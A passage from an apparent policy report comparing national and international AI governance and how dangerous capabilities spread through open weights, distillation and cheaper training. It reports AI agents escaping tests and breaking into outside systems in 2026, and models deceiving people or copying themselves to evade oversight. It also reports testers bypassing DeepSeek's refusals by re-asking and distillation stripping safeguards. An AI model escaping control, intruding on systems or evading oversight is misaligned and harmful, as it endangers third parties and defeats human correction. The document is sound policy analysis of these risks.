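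Consumer law might give voluntary promises some legal weight, though it was not designed to decide whether a laboratory should run a dangerous test. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had reviewed its safeguards when none had, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived them. Deception would be harder to argue if an agent broke into a stranger's computer despite safeguards the company had described honestly. The FTC would then have to show that the conduct was unfair, which requires substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

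### How China controls public AI services

China has no general AI statute, but it has several binding regulations, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, largely enforces. The main one, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, applies to services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. It took effect on 15 August 2023, and about two weeks earlier Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store. Local app stores give the regulator an effective means of control, because a chatbot they reject loses most of its market.

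In China, a company that has trained a model must assess its security and register the algorithm before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly. The company sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a security assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents, may test the service, and passes the case to the national office. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name, and the company can launch. A company that builds its product on a model already on the list follows a simpler local procedure. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative services had completed the full filing.

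A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, later turned into a national standard, shows what the assessment involves. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by building a chatbot that avoids every question about politics or history.

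These requirements are more concrete than anything in California's law. The content rules also serve censorship, since the Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". A high score therefore shows that a model fits the Chinese government's limits on speech, but gives little evidence of whether it can be dangerous in other ways.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label synthetic content, with a visible or audible mark on material that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms look for the hidden mark and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, synthetic. A user can ask for a file without the visible mark but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. As in India, someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out both marks.

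China's rules on human-like services, which imitate a person and form an emotional relationship with the user, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. Large services would also have needed a security assessment. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that the two companies were withdrawing their custom agents before the final rules took effect.

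China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The AI provision commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no specific duties. The amendment matters more for penalties, because it raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity violations from 1 million to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. It also lets the authorities act against foreigners whose conduct endangers China's networks in general, whereas the old version focused on attacks on critical infrastructure.

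### What China leaves to voluntary frameworks

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a powerful model and test agents internally without registering the model. If an agent escaped and broke into a bank, the cybersecurity and criminal laws would apply, but the generative AI rules would not have required anyone to examine the agent beforehand. These rules have no close equivalent to California's duty to assess internal use.

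The 2024 technical document tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. But these dangers are not among the 31 risks in the assessment, and the document sets no pass mark for them. Officials may ask about them in private, but the CAC does not publish its reviews. On the public evidence, a model could pass registration without anyone checking whether it can help a novice make a pathogen.

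Chinese institutions have dealt with these risks mainly through voluntary documents. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models adversarially, maintain safety teams and protect their infrastructure. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The standards committee's second AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, also discusses loss of control and knowledge of weapons.

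These documents show that Chinese experts take the same dangers seriously as American and European experts do. The documents may also become binding, since Chinese regulators often turn technical guidance into standards that they then use in approvals. For now, a Chinese company can sign the commitments and publish far less about its tests than SB 53 requires of an American rival. The Chinese government can also punish a company informally, for example by summoning its executives or delaying an approval, so a voluntary request from Chinese officials may put more pressure on a company than one from the White House. Outsiders have little chance of finding out how often the government punishes companies this way.

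### Six jurisdictions compared

| | Binding or not | Who is covered | Threshold | Test before release | Highest penalty | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | Voluntary AI guidelines; binding rules on synthetic content, data and some sectors | Platforms, data users and regulated firms | None | None required for models | ₹250 crore, for data protection violations | MeitY and sector regulators |
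| **EU** | Binding, with high-risk rules postponed | Developers of general-purpose models; sellers and users of high-risk AI | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developer evaluates models with systemic risk | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities |
| **South Korea** | Binding, with fines suspended for at least the first year | Providers of generative and high-impact AI; developers of very large models | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | Developer assesses risk; no state approval | 30 million won | Science ministry |
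| **Japan** | Statute without penalties | Companies and public bodies using or developing AI | None | None required | None | AI headquarters under the prime minister |
| **United States** | Binding in three states, in stages to 2028; federal accord voluntary | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developer publishes its own risk assessment; federal review voluntary | $1 million in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | State attorneys general and agencies |
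| **China** | Binding for public services; frontier safety frameworks voluntary | Providers of generative AI to the public | Influence on public opinion, not compute | Security assessment and filing, mainly about content | 10 million yuan for cybersecurity; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for personal data | CAC |

None of the six requires a government test for dangerous capabilities before a model is released. Where developers must test for such capabilities, they run the tests themselves or choose who does. An Indian law requiring an independent test before release would therefore go further than any of them, and India would have little foreign experience to draw on. India could start with a narrower power, such as a right to test a model when there is specific evidence of danger, while its safety institute learns how to run such tests.

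Compute thresholds are a poor guide to which models can cause harm. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each fragment, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American and South Korean ones, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading closed models of the time. A threshold can identify the companies that spend most on training, which are often the first to reach a new capability. It will miss some companies that reach the same capability later at lower cost, and these companies are more likely to publish their weights. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, but a lower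 threshold would also cover more harmless models.

The fines in the American state laws and in South Korea's AI law are too small to change a decision about a valuable product. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose about $17 million if postponing a release for a month cost it 1 per cent of that month's sales. That is more than five times the highest fine in New York or Illinois. A regulator that can keep the product off the market has much more influence, and China has used that power most routinely. For India, the power to suspend a service would be more useful than a large fine that a foreign developer might contest for years, provided that Indian businesses could do without the service during the suspension.

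## What have governments agreed internationally?

A country can do little to enforce its laws against a foreign company that wants nothing from it. International agreements could fill that gap. So far governments have concluded only one treaty on AI, and it deals with human rights and democratic institutions. Their other agreements consist of voluntary declarations, advisory bodies, and arrangements to test models or exchange information.

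### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, 11 non-member countries helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan.

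The convention mainly binds states in their own use of AI. If a government used AI to decide disability claims, it would have to assess the effects on people's rights, keep records of how the system worked, and give a rejected claimant enough information to challenge the decision. It would also have to consider whether to suspend or ban uses of AI that it judged incompatible with human rights.

The treaty is weaker on private companies. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it can choose between applying the convention's duties to them and taking "other appropriate measures". American negotiators pressed for this choice. Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, while the EU relies on its AI Act.

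The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries governments about frontier models. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although its other obligations under international law continue. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could matter after the escapes of 2026. An agent that copied patients' records during a test would interfere with their privacy, so a state that had joined the convention could not simply dismiss the incident as research.

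Albania signed the convention on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed under President Biden, but India and China have not signed. Signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the convention's duties. The convention takes effect at least three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. For example, a fifth ratification on 10 June would bring it into force on 1 October. The EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member.

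The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date of entry into force for the EU after Albania had signed. The only AI treaty therefore did not yet bind the EU, the largest party to have ratified it, almost two years after the signing ceremony.

Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. Other governments can question a report, but the convention creates no court and imposes no fines, and the parties are to settle disputes by negotiation.

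### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments have dealt with frontier models mainly at a series of summits, whose declarations are not legally binding. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. India, China, the United States and the other participants signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to identify shared risks and to build policies based on them, while accepting that these policies might differ between countries. They also supported a scientific report on the risks, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later led. India was one of about 30 countries that nominated experts to advise him.

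Governments came closest to defining a limit at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. India joined this statement, but China did not. The ministers planned to work on thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in Paris.

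Sixteen companies made a separate pledge in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, say at what point a risk became intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In 2025, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking this pledge. Unlike most legislation, the pledge covered developing a model as well as selling it. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether the risk had reached it.

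### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its statement, which did not include the thresholds planned in Seoul. The statement's first priority was wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. It listed safety among the qualities AI should have, alongside openness and inclusiveness, and also covered jobs and energy use.

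The statement said little about severe risks, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

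India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It wanted to show that a developing country could set the agenda, and to attract investment. NewsX (2026) reported that Vaishnaw, the IT minister, claimed infrastructure commitments of more than $250 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that many participants also hoped middle powers, which have some technical capacity but no leading laboratory, could keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

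The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact had 88 endorsers when the summit closed. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, says these include international organisations, though some reports call all 88 countries. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, later gave a total of 91. The United States and Britain, which had not endorsed the Paris statement, endorsed this one, as did China and the EU.

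The declaration's seven pillars, which India called chakras, cover access to AI resources, economic growth, trusted systems, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient AI. It attaches a voluntary initiative to most of them. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes affordable access to basic resources such as computing power. A Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere. A Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tools and benchmarks for testing systems. Other initiatives include a network of scientific institutions and a guide to retraining workers. The declaration also recognises voluntary security measures led by industry.

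CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes all of these as voluntary principles, so governments are not obliged to act on them.

Critics thought the broad support was a bad sign. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, took the American endorsement as evidence that the industry approved of the agenda and that the agenda would do little to protect the public. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told the news agency AFP that the commitments were not completely inconsequential, and he urged countries to make them binding. Michael Kratsios, the leader of the American delegation, had already ruled out binding commitments, saying in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

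There is a reasonable case for India's agenda. A country with few chips and no frontier laboratory gains little from an agreement that only restrains the leaders in AI, and it has no reason to help enforce one. For a clinic that cannot afford an AI system for reading X-rays, lack of access is a more immediate problem than the risk that a model might one day deceive its developer. Poorer countries will probably want access to safe models in return for supporting limits on dangerous ones.

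The New Delhi declaration encourages the diffusion of AI without distinguishing between a crop-advice tool and a general model that can also break into software. It does not call for testing models for dangerous capabilities before sharing them. The Seoul ministers had at least named two capabilities that might warrant such testing. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months after the New Delhi summit, the declaration gave governments no procedure to follow.

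### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Unlike the summits, the United Nations offers a permanent process open to all its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write an annual report, which must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but its experts do not need governments to approve a summary line by line. That should make the panel faster, though governments can more easily dismiss findings they had no part in approving.

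The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. India voted in favour. The members include Bengio and Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind India's AI guidelines. The panel also has American and Chinese members, so scientists from the two leading countries can work together even when their governments disagree about whether the panel should exist.

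The dialogue is the political forum, where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss AI governance and two co-chairs summarise the discussion. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was to present its first report, and the second for New York in 2027. The mandate does not allow the dialogue to adopt rules or the panel to demand information from developers. The panel's experts therefore rely largely on what laboratories choose to publish, which limits what they can find out about models still in testing.

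### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have staff who test frontier models. Ten of them, counting the EU as one, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The other nine were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

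The members run the same tests on the same models and compare results. This is useful because small differences in method, such as how a tester words a question or who grades the answer, can change a model's score. In one exercise published in 2025, testers checked models' safeguards in ten languages, including Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. A developer that tests only in English could miss this, and so could a foreign regulator that accepted its results.

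Neither India nor China was a founding member of the network. India's institute was not yet fully set up in October 2026. India can read the published methods, but outsiders have less say over which languages and dangers the network tests. In February 2025, Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

The network has no authority over companies, so it cannot stop anyone from selling a model, even when a joint test shows that a safeguard fails. Its members also depend on the access their own governments can secure.

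### The American–Chinese channel

Most frontier laboratories are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two countries could achieve more than any of the broader agreements. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but announced no result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

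After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue with the United States on AI. Washington had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first exchange on AI under Trump in September, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchange candid and constructive.

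Later that month, at Trump and Xi's summit in Washington, the two governments formally announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly the same, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council wrote "AI". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese promised it "in" November.

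The difference over the name would matter if the two governments wrote rules. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, so a rule about it might not cover the agents that caused trouble in 2026. Neither government seems to use the word in that sense.

More seriously, neither text defines an incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November talks should settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a side fails to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely trigger. But he pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system for companies to report serious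 incidents to it.

The United States has no such federal system. If an American company's test agent shut down a hospital in Shanghai, the company would have to notice, work out that its own agent was responsible, and tell the US government. If the company had lost track of its agents, Chinese officials might discover the attack first. They would then have to decide whether it was an accident while talking to American officials who knew less than they did.

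The channel could still help in that situation, because an honest "we don't know yet" is better than silence, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel staffed by technical specialists might be more likely to keep working during a political dispute than one between ministers, but the governments have not said who would staff it.

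Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

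Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. A day later Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be much broader than the 2024 nuclear understanding, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or who would monitor it. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", so the phrase could allow decisions with very little human control.

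It is unclear whether the officials held their November exchange. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, described it as planned for that month. Abiri wanted the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring it closer to regulation than exchanging methods does.

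Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggested that Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. If that is right, Trump could lose that willingness if China caught up.

India is not part of this channel, and it learned of the intrusions into Indian organisations' systems only because the American developers disclosed them. It could seek a similar arrangement with Washington, which would be easier to negotiate than a treaty because it would only need to set out who contacts whom and how quickly.

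### Limits, inspections and penalties

None of these agreements sets a binding limit on what an AI model may be able to do. The companies that made commitments at Seoul promised to stop at certain thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and can change them. The Council of Europe's convention requires its parties to consider bans on uses of AI, not on capabilities, and each party decides whether a ban is needed. A state could comply fully and still allow a laboratory to train a model that helps people make pathogens.

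None of these arrangements gives foreign or international inspectors a right to enter a laboratory or data centre. The convention requires each party to have its own oversight bodies, but not to let other parties check. The safety institutes test only the models that developers let them test. The American–Chinese channel depends on each side's account of what happened, and proposals for checking such accounts independently have not been adopted.

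The agreements carry no penalties because a declaration creates no legal duties, and the convention, which does, leaves enforcement to national courts and authorities. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. While that remains American policy, an international body with the power to punish violations would have no authority over most of the companies whose agents escaped in 2026.

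## Can a capability be kept from spreading once a model has it?

No agreement limits what a model may be able to do, so governments rely on whoever first develops a dangerous capability to contain it. The capability can spread even if nobody steals the weights. The developer can publish them, a rival can train a model on the first model's answers, or other laboratories can develop the same capability as training gets cheaper.

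### Publishing the weights

A developer publishes a model by uploading its weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, where people download them, retrain the model and upload new versions. Deleting the original page does not remove those copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, therefore describes the risk from publishing a highly capable cyber model as "persistent and irreversible".

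Attackers may not need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with attacks without objecting when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it.

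Hardware is a temporary obstacle to the spread of a capability, because one that needs a data centre when it first appears may run on a gaming computer a year later. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

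Publication matters more when the published models are more capable. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch based the estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch measured how far the best open-weight model available lagged behind the leading models, then averaged the daily figures. For example, if the best open-weight model on 1 May was about as good as the overall leader on 1 January, but clearly worse than every leader since, the lag for that day would be four months.

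The result depends on what counts as "about as good". Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these comparisons, even if it lost all the others. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag would have been six months.

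Epoch thinks the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased models, including some of the closed laboratories' best. An average over many subjects cannot show how far behind open models are in a particular dangerous skill.

AISI measured one such skill, cybersecurity, by giving models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

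The institute also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on their own. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and set up a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders in cybersecurity. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags on long attacks. That range is still lower than the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

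These results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI used only a few such networks and considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks. But the results may understate what the open-weight models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, as a determined attacker might. The tests did not cover biology.

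Later tests suggest a somewhat longer lag on cyber tasks. In October 2026, Epoch put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In their joint test, the British and American institutes used 41 real vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser to measure how far each model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. CAISI had already judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

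Open-weight models can lag closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable, because the lag measures the time since a closed model first reached their level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. Past delays have varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

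AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump, so governments should treat these dates as a reason to hurry rather than a forecast.

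### Distillation

Capabilities can also spread from a closed model through its answers, without anyone else seeing its weights. In distillation, a company sends the stronger model a large number of questions, such as programming tasks, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and most other leading providers forbid customers to distil their models into competing products.

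In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month.

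None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Liu (2026) noted in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims either. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, did not respond to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

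After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry said there was no evidence and that many American companies distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to have been made by copying them. CSET translated the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, three American security agencies issued an advisory about "systematic" distillation since 2024, CyberScoop reported. The ministry responded by calling distillation a neutral and common technique. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

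The ministry's point about timing somewhat weakens the claim that a Chinese company copied the newest American model, but does little to weaken the claim that it learned from earlier ones. The ministry also underestimates how fast distillation can be. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic's evidence is detailed but hard to check. The company attributed the accounts using its own records, such as network addresses and payment patterns, which outsiders cannot examine. It also competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported export controls against China. Even if its count of exchanges is right, the count does not show how much they improved the other models. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no proof of distillation in that case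 and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

The alleged scale has grown since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. If answers averaged 2,000 fragments of text, the total would be about 300 billion, or 2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Distillation therefore cannot replace the first and largest stage of training, and a company that relies on it still needs a lot of chips. It mainly helps in the later stages, where a model learns to reason through problems, write software and use tools, which are the skills the alleged campaigns targeted.

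Anthropic says its experiments show that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when those outputs contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with every subject. It adds that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. If independent researchers confirm the experimental findings, a developer could not keep these abilities from spreading by blocking questions about pathogens and malware.

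Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, is more optimistic, arguing in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that abilities gained this way might not last as detection improved. Anthropic announced better detection in February, yet it found a much larger campaign within months. Better detection may have revealed traffic it would previously have missed, but evidently did not deter the company behind the campaign. Lawfare doubts that anyone can stop the resale of access while it is so profitable, and considers penalties for particular companies more promising. The American government planned to put more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but did not.

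Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Keeping a model from the public seems to protect it, but it also prevents most defenders from using it.

### Cheaper training and compute thresholds

Even a developer that neither publishes nor sells anything cannot stop others from developing the same capability. Other laboratories learn that it is possible, read published research, hire experienced staff and find better methods. Better data and training techniques also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability each year.

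Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r every year. If the capability first took C₀, it takes C₀ / rᵗ after t years. This falls to a tenth of C₀ when rᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln r. The table applies this formula to a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| r | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
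| 16 | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

If r is 3, a government has two years before a developer with a tenth of the compute can reach the capability. If r is 16, it has ten months. Compute also gets cheaper as chips improve, so the cost of training falls faster than the table shows.

Estimates of r differ widely because researchers measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models trained between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. The margin of error ran from five to 14 months, so r could be between 1.8 and 5.3.

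Comparing test scores can give far higher values of r, as in two pairs of models from Epoch's data. DeepSeek-V3 came out about 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies an r of at least 2.8. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came out three months after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched it with an eighth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, r would be in the thousands, which is absurd as a forecast. The comparison mixes progress over time with the difference between two companies, one of which may have trained more efficiently from the start.

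Distillation can also inflate r, because when a company trains a model partly on a stronger model's answers, nobody adds the stronger model's training compute to the total. Some companies tune their models to public tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Reasoning models do extra calculation while answering, so they achieve more with the same training. Closed developers rarely publish their training compute, so many of the figures are estimates.

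Lawmakers who set a compute threshold cannot wait for researchers to settle this. American state laws and South Korea's set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a capability that first appears just above it can soon appear in models just below it. At r = 3, models trained with less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could have the capability after little more than two years. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to guess r. If they guessed 6, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and it would then cover a model like DeepSeek-V3 and many harmless ones. If r were 16, that threshold would still be too high.

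The problem has already arisen. Epoch rates Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, about level with Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released six months earlier. It estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. On these figures, Kimi K2.5 is under all of the thresholds and Grok 4 is over them.

To control a capability after it first appears, a law needs a test of what a model can do, or at least a power like the European Commission's to designate models that fall below the threshold. If India adopts a threshold, it would do better to use it to trigger notification and testing than to decide which models its safety rules cover.

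### Do defenders get a head start?

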